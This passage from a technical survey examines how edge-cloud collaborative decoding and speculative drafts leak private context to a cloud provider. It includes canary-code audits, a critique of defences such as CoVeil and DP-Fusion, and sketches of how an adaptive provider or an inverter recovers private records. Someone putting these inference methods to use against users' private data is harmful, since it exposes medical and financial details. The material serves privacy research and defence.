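| Word recall | 48.3 | 59.8 | 34.6 | 48.3 |
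| Span recall | 28.3 | 42.2 | 28.3 | 36.7 |
| Average token recall, K = 1 to 100 | 46.7 | 58.5 | 35.0 | 49.7 |

Moving the fusion to the device lowered span recall by more than five points for the Llama pair, but did not lower it for the Qwen pair. Even with fusion on the device, the Llama pair exposed slightly more evidence tokens than the Qwen pair did with fusion in the cloud, so the choice of models can matter as much as where the fusion happens.

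The Llama and Qwen pairs differ in too many ways to identify the cause of the gap. Llama's small model has twice as many parameters as Qwen's and may read the passage better. The Llama pair also answered 66% of the questions correctly, compared with 59% for the Qwen pair, and better explanations may include more of the evidence. But size alone may not explain the gap. In the maths experiments by Yuan and colleagues, small models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters had similar charges, 57 and 52 nats, at the same evidence weight. Flemings and colleagues found that larger OPT models generally relied less on the context.

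Llama's vocabulary is smaller, at 128,256 tokens against 151,643, so a list of 100 tokens covers slightly more of it. Its tokeniser may also split medical terms into more common pieces. Answer length could matter too, but the audit doesn't report it for either pair. Instruction training could also matter. In tests by Flemings and colleagues, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B had a context influence of 66.4 on medical questions, compared with 37.0 for the base version.

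Part of the difference may come from the models' training data rather than from a leak. Flemings and colleagues compared OPT-1.3B with GPT-Neo 1.3B, which had seen medical abstracts in training. GPT-Neo's responses overlapped more with the private abstracts, but removing those abstracts changed its predictions less. Evidence recall can also overstate the leak if the models memorized the exam questions in training.

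Models also differ widely in how much they leak when the secrets are random, and so can't have been memorised. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports attempts to recover a four-digit secret from single models' ordinary outputs. With the best prompts, the attack recovered the full secret 82% of the time from Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% of the time from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but did no better than chance with Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano. An audit of one pair of models is therefore a poor guide to how much another pair leaks. Testing small models of different sizes from one family, with the same large model and answer length, would separate some of the possible causes.

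| Setting | Effect on the leak | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More tokens uploaded per step | Increases it, with much of the rise at small K | Moderate: measured in fused decoding, but without a control |
| Longer answers | Increase it, with diminishing returns | Strong for single models, indirect for fused decoding |
| Cloud used only for the opening | Probably reduces it | Weak: the fused test measured quality only |
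| Lower temperature, cloud-side | Little change if the cloud knows the temperature | Mathematical argument, no fused test |
| Lower temperature, edge-side | Makes each token that the context changes more revealing | Mathematical argument, no fused test |
| Narrower top-k or top-p | Hampers an inverter that sees one step | Moderate for single models, untested in fused decoding |
| Higher α, cloud-side | Changes it only through the answer so far | Follows from the protocol, size unmeasured |
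| Higher α, edge-side | Limits the context's influence, with no leak at α = 1 | Mathematical argument, supported by related fused tests |
| Llama pair instead of Qwen | Higher evidence recall | Moderate: measured in fused decoding, but only two pairs and no known cause |

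## Planted secrets and rejected drafts

Fused decoding is slow over a network because the two machines exchange a message for every token. Speculative decoding needs fewer messages because the small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model in the cloud checks them all at once. But if the small model has been given a private document, its guesses can contain parts of it, and the cloud normally receives every guess, including those the large model rejects.

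### Draft, check and replace

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) introduced speculative decoding in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* and ran Google's T5-XXL 2 to 3 times as fast. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023) described a very similar method in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* and made a 70-billion-parameter model 2 to 2.5 times as fast. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the standard procedure for each round.

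1. The small model writes a draft of several tokens.
2. The large model computes its own probabilities at every position of the draft in a single run.
3. Going from left to right, the large model accepts each token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is its own probability for the token and q is the small model's.
4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement. To do so, it subtracts the small model's distribution from its own, sets negative values to zero and rescales.
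5. If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one token of its own.

The resulting text has exactly the distribution it would have if the large model had written it alone. In the hospital example, the small model's probabilities for naloxone, glucose and thiamine were (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), and the large model's were (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). The small model drafts "naloxone" 70% of the time, and the cloud accepts it with probability 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. The cloud always accepts the other two drugs. It rejects half of all drafts, all of them "naloxone", and replaces them with "glucose" four fifths of the time and "thiamine" the rest. The final answer is therefore "naloxone" 20% of the time, "glucose" 50% and "thiamine" 30%, which matches the large model's probabilities.

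The answer therefore contains no trace of the patient's record, but half of the time the cloud has received the word "naloxone" before generating something else.

The user gets little in return except speed. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on questions about private documents, this set-up scored 0.266 on one collection, compared with 0.262 for the cloud model alone.

### What a rejected draft gives away

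Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bank statement. The user asks whether a $5,000 transfer is possible, and the small model, which has access to the statement, drafts "Yes, your balance of $12,480 covers it." The cloud model has only the question, so it rejects the draft and answers "It depends on your balance." The answer contains nothing private, but the rejected draft has already put the balance on the provider's server. Removing private details from the question wouldn't prevent this, because the small model writes its drafts from the original document.

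They also prove that a draft can reveal a secret completely while the answer reveals nothing. Let the private context X be either 0 or 1, say a negative or positive test result, and let the vocabulary have three tokens, a₀, a₁ and b. The small model always drafts a₀ if X is 0 and a₁ if X is 1. The large model, which can't see X, always writes b. It gives the drafted token a probability of zero, so it rejects the draft and replaces it with b. The answer is b in both cases, but the cloud has received either a₀ or a₁ and knows the result. In symbols:

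I(X; T | V, Y) = H(X)

H(X) is the initial uncertainty about X. The left-hand side is how much the transcript T reduces that uncertainty for someone who already knows the public query V and the answer Y. The two are equal, so no uncertainty remains. With more tokens, the same construction works for a longer secret. The proof shows only that such models can exist, so an experiment is needed to measure how often real models leak.

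If the cloud runs both the acceptance test and the replacement step, as in the standard procedure, the device has to upload probabilities from the small model along with the drafts. The acceptance test uses the small model's probability for each drafted token, and the replacement step uses its whole distribution at the rejected position.

### Letting the cloud write the drafts

A designer could reverse the roles. The cloud would sample a draft from its own distribution, and the device would accept or replace each token so that the answer follows a target distribution that uses the private context. The drafts would then contain nothing private. Yuan and colleagues show that a common way of limiting the leak still fails in this design. That method measures how far the private context shifts each token's distribution and caps the total across tokens.

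Suppose the target is the fused distribution from the hospital example, (0.55, 0.22, 0.23). The penalty for shifting away from the cloud's distribution, (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), is the target's Kullback–Leibler divergence from it, about 0.31 nats. If the cloud drafts "naloxone", the device always accepts. It accepts "glucose" with probability 0.22/0.5, or 44%, and "thiamine" with probability 0.23/0.3, or 77%. Overall, it rejects 35% of drafts and always replaces them with "naloxone".

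Without the patient's record, the target would be the cloud's own distribution and the device would accept every token. A single disagreement between the draft and the final token therefore shows the cloud that private information changed the answer. It also reveals the direction of the change, because the device rejects only tokens that are less likely under the target than under the cloud's distribution, and replaces them only with tokens that are more likely. The divergence measures how much more probable an observation is with the private context than without it, so it is infinite for a disagreement that can't happen without that context. The figure of 0.31 nats is correct for the answer token alone, but it leaves out what the cloud learns by comparing that token with its own draft.

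If the device ignored the draft and sampled independently, a disagreement would mean much less, because two independent samples from the cloud's own distribution differ 62% of the time.

A weaker guarantee, based on the sum of the rejection probabilities, still holds. At 35% per token, the sum passes 100% at the third token, and the guarantee no longer limits what the cloud could learn, though the cloud hasn't necessarily learned the whole record. Yuan and colleagues propose a protocol, ADLER, that avoids this problem by having the cloud send its most likely tokens instead of random ones.

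### Ninety-six documents with a hidden code

To test whether private drafts leak in practice, Yuan and colleagues planted a random six-digit code in each of 96 documents made from the passages of a public question-answering collection. A sentence in each document described the code as a named person's private account code. Half of the questions asked for the code, and the other half were the collection's original questions. They then searched everything the cloud received for the full code.

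Of the 48 sessions that asked for the code, the table gives the number in which the code appeared in the answer or reached the cloud by another route. The last column shows word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1, on the other 48 questions. The last six rows use ADLER's messages, in which the device sends only the beginning of the answer so far. A cap limits the total leakage charge per answer.

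| System | Code in answer | Code sent outside the answer | Score on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud model alone, question only | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Small model alone | 47 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Full document uploaded | 48 | 48 | 0.51 |
| Private drafts | 0 | 5 | 0.27 |
| ADLER, cap of 4 nats | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| ADLER, cap of 16 nats | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| ADLER, no cap | 46 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Rule similar to *CoSteer*'s, no cap | 22 | 0 | 0.26 |
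| Weighted average, cap of 16 nats | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Weighted average, no cap | 46 | 0 | 0.32 |

In 5 of 48 sessions (10.4%), the private drafts sent to the cloud contained the full code, although none of the answers did. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval is 3.5% to 22.7%, so this is only a rough estimate. On the questions that didn't ask for the code, only the full upload exposed it.

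The drafts were probably too short to show the full extent of the leak. Each was five tokens long, and Qwen2.5, the model family in this test, uses a separate token for each digit, so a six-digit code must have arrived over at least two drafts. Longer drafts might expose the code more often.

Despite the zeros for ADLER in the third column, the cloud did see the code. It receives the answer, and without a cap, 46 of 48 answers contained the code. The provider therefore got the code far more often than with private drafts, but the user could see it happening. Someone looking up their own account code would do better with the small model alone, which found it 47 times and sent nothing to the cloud.

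The researchers found no hidden exposure in 48 sessions, but the true rate could still be as high as 6.1% (a one-sided 95% limit), so they also reconstructed the device's messages from the public query, the answer and the cloud's replies. The reconstructed messages matched the real ones in all 57,372 transcripts from systems of this type, so the messages contained nothing private beyond the answer.

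Unfortunately, the audit reports no results for cloud-side fusion. The same test would show how often an uploaded top-10 or top-100 list reveals an unguessable secret.

### What a random code can and cannot measure

The method comes from research on memorisation. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) inserted sentences such as "The random number is 281265017" into a language model's training data and measured how much better than random someone with access to the model could guess the secrets. Researchers call such a planted secret a canary.

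Canaries have an advantage over the word overlap that Zhang and colleagues measured in their 2026 audit, because the chance of guessing a canary is known. A blind guess at a six-digit code has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. The difference between five exposures in 48 sessions and the cloud-only control's 0 in 48 falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.056). But with one blind guess per session, the chance of getting even one code right in 48 sessions is about 1 in 20,000, so the leak is real, though its rate is uncertain.

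The audit also misses partial and reworded leaks. A session in which the cloud receives five of the six digits counts as no exposure, even though only ten codes remain possible. The search would also miss a draft that gave the code in words. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) searches slightly more broadly for its 16-character secrets, ignoring spaces and punctuation and also decoding base64, a common way of rewriting data as text. Even that wouldn't catch a paraphrase, and paraphrases matter more for ordinary documents, where "trouble breathing" reveals as much as "dyspnoea".

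Real documents also rarely contain a single, clearly labeled random secret. A diagnosis usually appears in several places and affects the answers to many questions that don't ask for it. Finding no exposure on the 48 unrelated questions therefore gives little reassurance about medical records. Canaries can look more like ordinary language. *ContextLeak* (2025), which audits methods for protecting private examples in a prompt, uses false statements such as "The sun rises in the west" alongside random strings. A similar test for drafts could plant randomly chosen diagnoses and count how often the cloud identifies the right one. The probability of a correct guess would still be known, and the test would allow for paraphrase.

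Searching for text also can't detect what the cloud might infer from the pattern of accepted and rejected drafts. Even an outsider can learn from this pattern. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) used only the sizes of encrypted packets to identify which of 50 medical questions a user had asked, with 78 to 100% accuracy across four kinds of speculative decoding.

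### SpecSteer and AsymSpec

Yuan and colleagues name two published systems in which a small model drafts for a large model that has less context. Both systems also steer the large model towards the context, which the private-drafts test does not do, so the test's 10.4% result isn't an estimate for either system.

Lv, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecSteer*, present a system for personalised writing, from the same institutions as *CoSteer*. The small model drafts on the user's device from their personal history. The cloud runs the large model and a copy of the small model that hasn't seen the history, and accepts each token with probability

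min(1, p_L / (λ · p_S⁻))

Here p_S⁻ is the probability from the copy without the history, and λ sets how strict the check is. If the cloud rejects a token, it sends a short list of scores to the device, which adds its private adjustment and picks the replacement. With λ at 0.1, the system ran 2.36 times as fast as the large model alone.

Lv and colleagues say that their design preserves privacy because the user's history stays on the device and the cloud never receives the small model's private probabilities. Both points are true, but the device also sends the token IDs of every draft to the cloud, according to an appendix. With λ at its default of 0.5, the cloud accepted only 53 to 57% of drafted tokens, so the provider receives a good deal of text that may never appear in the answer. Lv and colleagues don't discuss rejected drafts, though they say in their limitations that other privacy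 techniques could be added to protect "output tokens".

Accepted drafts also leak, and SpecSteer's check makes private details more likely to be accepted. Ordinary speculative decoding would usually reject a digit of the planted code, because the small model gives it a probability near 1 while the cloud gives it perhaps 0.1. In SpecSteer, the copy without the history would also give it about 0.1. At λ = 0.5 the formula then gives 0.1/0.05, which is above 1, so the cloud accepts the digit. The user and the provider would probably both get the right code.

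The provider can also use the check to pick out private words. The check calculates how likely each drafted token would be without the user's history, so a token that scores very low probably came from that history.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on SpecSteer, designed *AsymSpec* to save computation. Its small model reads a long document while the large one reads a shortened version. On questions about long documents, this method scored 59.7, compared with 45.0 for the shortened text alone and 65.5 when the large model read everything. The researchers measured its speed on a single accelerator and make no privacy claim for it, mentioning privacy only in connection with other designs such as SpecSteer. If one organisation runs both models and already holds the document, the drafts reveal nothing new to it. The leak would appear only if someone put the small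 model on a user's device and the large one in the cloud.

Splitting the models this way is a common proposal. *PipeSD* (2026), a system for speeding up speculative decoding between devices and the cloud, lists better data privacy as an advantage of the split because devices choose which tasks to upload. The cloud still receives the drafts for any task they upload.

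## Defences that send less or add noise

In cloud-side fusion, the device chooses what to upload, so it can protect the user by uploading fewer probabilities or adding noise to them. In edge-side fusion, the device has fewer options because it has to send a token at every step. In the 2026 audit, Zhang and colleagues tested several defences of both kinds and proposed their own, CoVeil, which had the best reported results. Judging by its formulas, however, most of CoVeil's apparent benefit in cloud-side fusion seems to come from leaving out information that the cloud still has.

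### Uploading only the top few probabilities

In the simplest defence, the device uploads only the small model's B most likely tokens and their probabilities, and the cloud treats all other tokens' probabilities as zero. CoGenesis does this with B = 10 if its small model's logits go to the cloud. The audit makes B adjustable and tests nine values from 1 to 100.

In the hospital example with B = 1, the device uploads only "naloxone, 0.7", which gives fused scores of 0.55 for naloxone, 0.15 for glucose and 0.09 for thiamine. The answer is still naloxone, and the cloud doesn't receive the small model's scores for the other two drugs.

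A small B can also change the answer. Suppose the small model's probabilities were 0.45 for naloxone, 0.40 for glucose and 0.15 for thiamine. If the device sends all three, glucose wins by 0.43 to 0.375, because the large model gives it a much higher probability. With B = 1, the device sends only the probability for naloxone, which then wins by 0.375 to 0.15. The device can't predict when this will happen without the large model's probabilities.

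Some systems also reduce what the cloud sends to the device. *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cuts that traffic by up to 67.4% by leaving out tokens from languages the user doesn't need. This saves bandwidth but doesn't limit what the cloud learns, since the cloud itself computed the numbers it sends.

### Adding Gaussian noise

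The audit's noise defence, DP-Logit, adds random numbers from a normal (Gaussian) distribution to the small model's output before the upload. "DP" stands for differential privacy, a formal limit on how much a change in the private data can alter the chance of any output. The parameter ε sets this limit, and a smaller ε requires more noise. Zhang and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 64 and found that noise reduced the leak only when accuracy also dropped sharply.

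The size of the vocabulary helps explain why. Suppose the device adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to all 152,000 probabilities. The largest of those draws is typically about 4.4 standard deviations above zero, or roughly 0.9. At α = 0.3, this gives some arbitrary token a fused score of about 0.62, which would probably beat naloxone's 0.55, and the answer would soon become gibberish.

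For its noise defence, the audit cites *Less is More* (Ji and Li, 2023). The classic Gaussian mechanism spreads noise over every dimension of the output. The mechanism in *Less is More* puts all of it along one randomly chosen direction, so the noise is less likely to overwhelm the result. The audit describes DP-Logit only as adding Gaussian noise, so it is unclear whether DP-Logit uses this version.

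Independent noise on every logit may also hide less than it seems to. Qwen2.5-1.5B computes its logits from a hidden state of 1,536 numbers, so a cloud that has the model's weights can search for the hidden state that best fits the 152,000 noisy values. With a standard least-squares fit, only about 1% of the noise's variance would remain in the reconstructed logits, which cuts its standard deviation to about a tenth. This processing cannot weaken a valid differential-privacy guarantee, but it can make noise chosen without a formal analysis less protective than intended.

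### How CoVeil decides what to upload

Top-B upload and DP-Logit treat every step the same way, whereas CoVeil makes a new decision at each step based on both models' probabilities. It needs no extra training. In cloud-side fusion, it works as follows.

1. The cloud sends the large model's probabilities, p_L, to the device.
2. The device takes the small model's K most likely tokens as candidates. It also works out y*, the token that would win if the two models' full distributions were fused.
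3. For each candidate, the device calculates the utility of uploading its probability, meaning how much this would increase y*'s average lead over the candidates.
4. It also calculates a privacy cost, which is the gap between the two models' probabilities for that token. A large gap suggests that the private context has influenced the small model.
5. The device uploads the probability only if the utility is greater than λ times the cost. The weight λ sets how much privacy counts.
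6. The cloud fuses what it receives with p_L, treats everything else as zero, and picks the top token.

The paper combines steps 3 to 5 into one score for each candidate i, and the device uploads the probability if the score is negative:

g(i) = −(1 − α) · p_S(i) · (w(i) − 1/K) + λ · |p_S(i) − p_L(i)|

Here w(i) is 1 if i is the winning token y* and 0 otherwise.

### Why it uploads at most one probability

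For any token other than the winner, w(i) is 0, so the first part of the score is (1 − α) · p_S(i)/K, which is positive. This makes sense, because uploading a rival's probability can only reduce the winner's lead. The second part is never negative, so only the winning token can have a negative score. CoVeil therefore uploads at most one probability per step, even at λ = 0.

The paper describes the method as selecting a set of probabilities and doesn't mention this limit, but its results are consistent with it. If the device uploads at most one token, evidence recall should be the same whether the audit counts the top token or the top 100. On MedPriv, the average over all cutoffs from 1 to 100 is within 0.2 percentage points of the value at 100 for every λ. Raising the number of candidates from 50 to 1,000 also changed none of the reported results.

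For the winning token, the device uploads the probability if

|p_S − p_L| < (1 − α) · (1 − 1/K) · p_S / λ

With α = 0.3, K = 100 and λ = 1, the right-hand side is 0.693 · p_S, so the device sends the probability only if the cloud's probability is between about 0.31 and 1.69 times the small model's.

Naloxone narrowly fails this test, because the large model gives it a probability of 0.2 and the small model 0.7, a ratio of 0.29. The device therefore sends nothing, and the cloud writes its own most likely token, "glucose". CoVeil withholds the small model's probability when the two models differ most, which is often when the private record affects the answer most.

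### Results in cloud-side fusion

The table shows the results for the Qwen pair, in percent. The device sends data only if the cloud's probability for the winning token, divided by the small model's, falls within the range in the second column. That range comes from the formula above with K = 100.

| λ | Range for sending | MedPriv accuracy | MedPriv token recall | MedPriv word recall | CommPriv accuracy | CommPriv token recall |
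|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 59.6 | 56.6 | 48.2 | 70.8 | about 56 |
| 0 | any | 59.4 | 13.7 | 5.7 | 70.8 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 0.31–1.69 | 59.0 | 13.4 | 5.5 | 70.6 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 0.65–1.35 | 55.8 | 10.5 | 2.9 | 66.1 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 0.83–1.17 | 53.8 | 7.5 | 0.6 | 62.0 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 0.91–1.09 | 52.5 | 6.4 | 0.1 | 57.5 | 2.4 |
| 16 | 0.96–1.04 | 51.9 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 54.7 | 2.0 |

At about 59% accuracy on MedPriv, CoVeil exposed 13.4% of the evidence tokens, compared with 28.3% for top-B upload and 24.4% for DP-Fusion. The paper reports reductions of 75.7% on MedPriv and 87.2% on CommPriv, with accuracy losses of at most 0.2 points.

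Almost all of this improvement occurs at λ = 0, when the privacy term has no effect. Recall on MedPriv falls from 56.6% to 13.7% at that setting, and raising λ to 1 lowers recall by only another 0.3 points. The reported 75.7% reduction matches the results at λ = 0 and 0.5, which are identical. Most of the benefit therefore comes from sending one token instead of a long list, not from judging which tokens are sensitive.

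CoVeil has an advantage over top-B upload for a similar reason. With the large model's probabilities, the device can work out which token will be chosen and send only that one. Under top-B upload, the device can't identify that token in advance, so it has to send more tokens to make it reasonably likely that the chosen one is included.

### What the cloud can still see

Whenever the device uploads a token's probability, that token becomes the next token of the answer. At λ = 0, the device always sends the next token, as long as it is among the small model's top K tokens. The cloud therefore receives the answer one token at a time, with a probability for each token. In undefended edge-side fusion, the cloud receives the answer without those probabilities.

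The cloud therefore has slightly more information with cloud-side CoVeil at λ = 0 than with undefended edge-side fusion. But the audit reports a token recall of 13.7% for CoVeil and 43.0% for edge-side fusion, because it counts the large model's own top tokens only in edge-side fusion.

If the audit had counted those tokens in both modes, cloud-side recall under CoVeil would have been about 43% at λ = 0, and probably not much lower at λ = 1. This is inferred from the paper's formulas and edge-side results; the paper doesn't draw this conclusion itself. The 28.3% for top-B upload and the 24.4% for DP-Fusion also leave out those tokens.

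The 13.7% is still informative because, at λ = 0, it is roughly the share of evidence tokens that the answer repeats. For larger λ, the audit leaves out answer tokens that the cloud chose without an upload, even though the cloud can read them. Some of the later decline in recall may therefore be an artefact of how tokens are counted.

The reconstruction test has a similar gap, because the attacker's prompt leaves out the answer. This matters little without a defence, since the answer's tokens are nearly always in the exposed sets. With CoVeil at a high λ, however, the attacker loses much of the answer, even though a real provider would have all of it.

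CoVeil removes a real danger by limiting the cloud to at most one probability per step. Without a defence, the cloud can receive whole distributions, which are enough to run an inverter like PILS. In effect, CoVeil makes cloud-side fusion close to edge-side fusion, which a designer could have chosen instead. It doesn't save a round trip either, because the device needs the cloud's probabilities before it can decide what to send.

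### The unexplained 6%

As λ rises, token recall on MedPriv levels off near 6%, while word recall falls almost to zero. The paper doesn't explain this.

Word fragments and digits may account for some of the remaining recall. At λ = 16, the device sends a probability only if the two models' predictions are nearly the same. This often happens on the second half of a long word, because the first half makes it nearly certain. Such a fragment can match a token in the private evidence without forming a complete word. Medical terms break into more pieces than everyday words, which would explain why recall levels off lower on CommPriv, at about 2%.

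Span recall also stays above zero, at 4.7% on MedPriv. The paper's formula gives partial credit for each token of a phrase, so fragments raise span recall even when no whole word appears. The hospital example in the account of the audit counted only complete phrases.

The measuring software might also be the cause. At λ = 8, the device sends nothing at 83.3% of steps. A program that takes the top 100 entries of an empty list may return arbitrary tokens, and some of these would match evidence by accident. This would add a roughly constant amount to token recall, which fits the slow change in the gap between token and word recall, from 8.0 points at λ = 0 to 5.8 at λ = 16. Only inspecting the code could confirm this or rule it out.

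### CoVeil in edge-side fusion

With edge-side fusion, the device can't stay silent, so CoVeil chooses which token to send. The candidates are the K tokens with the highest fused probability. The device picks the one with the lowest value of

J(i) = −[p_fuse(i) − p_fuse(y*)] + λ · [p_S(i) − p_L(i)]

The first bracket measures how far the token falls below the top token after fusion. The second is positive for tokens that the small model scores higher than the large one does, which CoVeil treats as a sign of private influence. Unlike the cloud-side cost, the second bracket can be negative, so CoVeil rewards tokens that the large model scores higher.

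The formula becomes simpler if p_fuse is written out in full. The term p_fuse(y*) is the same for every candidate, so it can't affect the choice. Collecting the rest shows that the device picks the token with the highest value of

(α + λ) · p_L(i) + (1 − α − λ) · p_S(i)

This is the ordinary fusion rule with the large model's weight raised from α to α + λ. At α = 0.3, setting λ to 0.5 is therefore the same as raising the large model's weight to 0.8, except that the choice is limited to K candidates. At λ = 0.7 the private context has no influence on the choice, and above that it makes the tokens it supports less likely to be chosen.

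In the hospital example, the device still writes "naloxone" at λ = 0.2 but switches to "glucose" at λ = 0.4. At λ = 1, naloxone scores 0.05, glucose 0.62 and thiamine 0.33.

The table gives the reported results for the Qwen pair, in percent.

| λ | Equivalent fusion weight | MedPriv accuracy | MedPriv token recall | CommPriv accuracy | CommPriv token recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 59.3 | 43.0 | 70.6 | 36.7 |
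| 0.5 | 0.8 | 58.2 | 42.0 | 66.9 | 35.5 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 56.3 | 40.4 | 60.3 | 34.4 |
| 1.75 | 2.05 | 47.2 | 35.3 | 46.7 | 32.1 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 41.4 | 33.2 | 40.2 | 31.0 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 20.2 | 25.6 | 18.1 | 26.6 |

The protection is weak relative to the loss in accuracy. On MedPriv, setting λ to 1 lowers recall by 2.6 points and accuracy by 3.0 points. On CommPriv, setting λ to 0.5 lowers recall by about 1 point and accuracy by 3.7 points.

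High values of λ make little sense for the user, because a defended pair that scores below a single model has no advantage over it. The better model alone answers 44.5% of MedPriv questions and 55.9% of CommPriv questions correctly, and using one model alone sends nothing derived from the private passage to the cloud. The strongest tested setting that still beats a single model on MedPriv is λ = 1.75, with a recall of 35.3%. On CommPriv it is λ = 1, with a recall of 34.4%, only about 2 points below the undefended figure.

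This also affects the comparison with InvisibleInk, another edge-side defence, which limits how far the small model can pull each token away from the large model's choice. At a recall of about 33.2% on MedPriv, CoVeil kept the fused distribution's top token at 67.1% of steps, compared with 32.1% for InvisibleInk. The paper also reports an accuracy advantage of 7.2% for CoVeil at matched leakage. CoVeil may well be better, but its accuracy at that recall is only 41.4%, so the user would do better with a single model.

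### Accuracies that don't fit the formulas

The reported accuracies are hard to reconcile with the published rule. At λ = 0.7, the device should follow the large model, which never receives the passage. Accuracy should therefore match the large model's own, which is 35.6% on CommPriv and at most 44.5% on MedPriv. But the reported accuracies on either side of that value are much higher, at 66.9% (λ = 0.5) and 60.3% (λ = 1) on CommPriv, and 58.2% (λ = 0.5) and 56.3% (λ = 1) on MedPriv.

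The cloud-side results raise a similar question. At λ = 16, the device uploads a probability only when the models nearly agree, so the large model should write most of the answer alone. Yet CommPriv accuracy is 54.7%, about 19 points above the large model's score. A few uploads at uncertain moments could lead the large model to a different answer, but that seems a large effect for so few uploads.

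The code may differ from the formulas, perhaps by scaling the two terms differently, or the team may have tested the large model alone under different conditions. This matters beyond CoVeil because, if the edge-side formula is right, λ = 0.7 provides the control that the audit lacks, since the answers at that setting would not depend on the private passage. On MedPriv, recall at that setting would be between 40.4% and 42.0%, so hardly any of the undefended 43.0% would come from a leak. The high accuracies make this doubtful, because they suggest that the passage was still helping. Running the large model alone under the same conditions would resolve this.

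### Attackers who know the rule

CoVeil has no formal guarantee, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They note that λ is not a privacy budget like ε, and that their comparisons with differentially private methods cover only measured leakage and accuracy. So CoVeil's lower recall than DP-Fusion's doesn't mean it is safer against an untested attack. Yuan and colleagues also list no formal bound for CoVeil in either mode.

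The attacker in the tests also didn't adapt to the defence. It was the same prompted model as in the undefended runs, and its prompt didn't explain the rule CoVeil uses to choose what to send. A provider would probably know that rule, since the method is public, and could use it in at least two ways.

In cloud-side fusion, the provider can learn something even when the device uploads nothing. Suppose this happens in the hospital example with λ = 1. If the small model had given glucose a probability of 0.46 or more, fusion would have chosen glucose, and glucose would have passed the test for sending. The provider can therefore infer that the small model gave glucose a probability below 0.46, so something in the patient's record may point to another drug.

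In edge-side fusion, the provider can work backwards from the tokens the device avoids. For example, another patient's record suggests low blood sugar, so the small model gives glucose 0.8 and the other two drugs 0.1 each. At λ = 4, the private context counts heavily against glucose, and the device writes "thiamine" instead. A provider that knows the rule can calculate that the small model rated glucose at least 0.26 higher than thiamine. The provider therefore learns which drug the record supports, while the user gets the wrong advice.

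A defence that hid every probability would still reveal the text of the answer, and some inverters can recover the prompt from that text alone. Ye and colleagues built one such inverter and found that common defences gave only limited protection against it. They tested single models, and no one has yet tried a text-only inverter on answers produced with CoVeil.

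## Protocols with a proven limit on leakage

CoVeil reduces the leakage measured with one particular attack, but a better attack might recover more. A proof can cover every attacker, including future ones with much stronger models, as long as it accounts for everything the attacker sees. DP-Fusion and InvisibleInk have such proofs for text written by a single model. ADLER, the protocol that Yuan and colleagues tested with planted codes, extends the idea to two models that exchange messages.

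### Measuring the influence of private text

All three proofs establish a limit on how much the private text can change the probabilities of what an observer sees. In the hospital example, the fused probabilities of naloxone, glucose and thiamine are 0.55, 0.22 and 0.23 with the patient's record. Suppose they would be 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 without it.

Differential privacy limits the largest change. A randomised method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two inputs D and D′ that differ in one protected item and any set S of outputs,

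Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

The small number δ allows for rare failures. In the example, the probability of "naloxone" changes most, by a factor of 2.75, so with δ = 0, ε must be at least ln 2.75, or about 1.01, for this token.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead averages the logarithms of these ratios, which gives 0.31 nats. This average can be small even when some rare outputs reveal a lot. The Rényi divergence of order 2 gives large ratios more weight, and is 0.58 here. Mutual information is the average amount an observer learns about the private text, and a limit on the KL divergence from a fixed public reference also limits it.

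*The Role of Interactivity in Local Differential Privacy* (2019) states that privacy losses add up. A 200-token answer with an ε of 0.1 per token therefore has a total ε of 20. The paper also states that further processing of a protected output cannot weaken the guarantee.

### DP-Fusion

*DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to paraphrase a document without giving away its sensitive parts. The user or a tagging program first marks those parts and sorts them into groups, such as names, dates and code numbers. The model then writes the paraphrase one token at a time.

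1. It computes a public distribution from the document with all marked parts blanked out.
2. For each group, it computes a private distribution from the document with only that group restored.
3. It mixes each private distribution with the public one, using the largest private share that keeps the Rényi divergence between the mixture and the public distribution, in both directions, below a cap.
4. It averages the mixtures and draws the next token at random.

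The divergence never falls as the private share grows, so the program can find the largest allowed share by repeatedly halving the search range. Suppose there is one group, with a public distribution of (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and a private distribution of (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). A cap of 0.10, the loosest that Thareja and colleagues tested, allows a private share of about 26%. Naloxone's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.33, but glucose remains the most likely token at 0.40.

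The DP-Fusion paper tests its method with Qwen2.5-7B on 100 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. An attacker who knew the model and the redacted document had to pick the true names, dates or codes out of five candidates, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The best attack succeeded 63% of the time on ordinary paraphrases, but with DP-Fusion it succeeded only 26% of the time at the strictest cap and 29% at the loosest.

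Simply deleting the marked parts before paraphrasing gave 28%, so most of the protection in this test came from redaction. DP-Fusion's text was also hardly better than the text produced with redaction. Perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts the original document, was 1.43 to 1.46 with DP-Fusion, 1.46 with redaction and 1.03 with the full document. Thareja and colleagues expect a larger advantage when a document contains more sensitive text, and report one on a medical collection.

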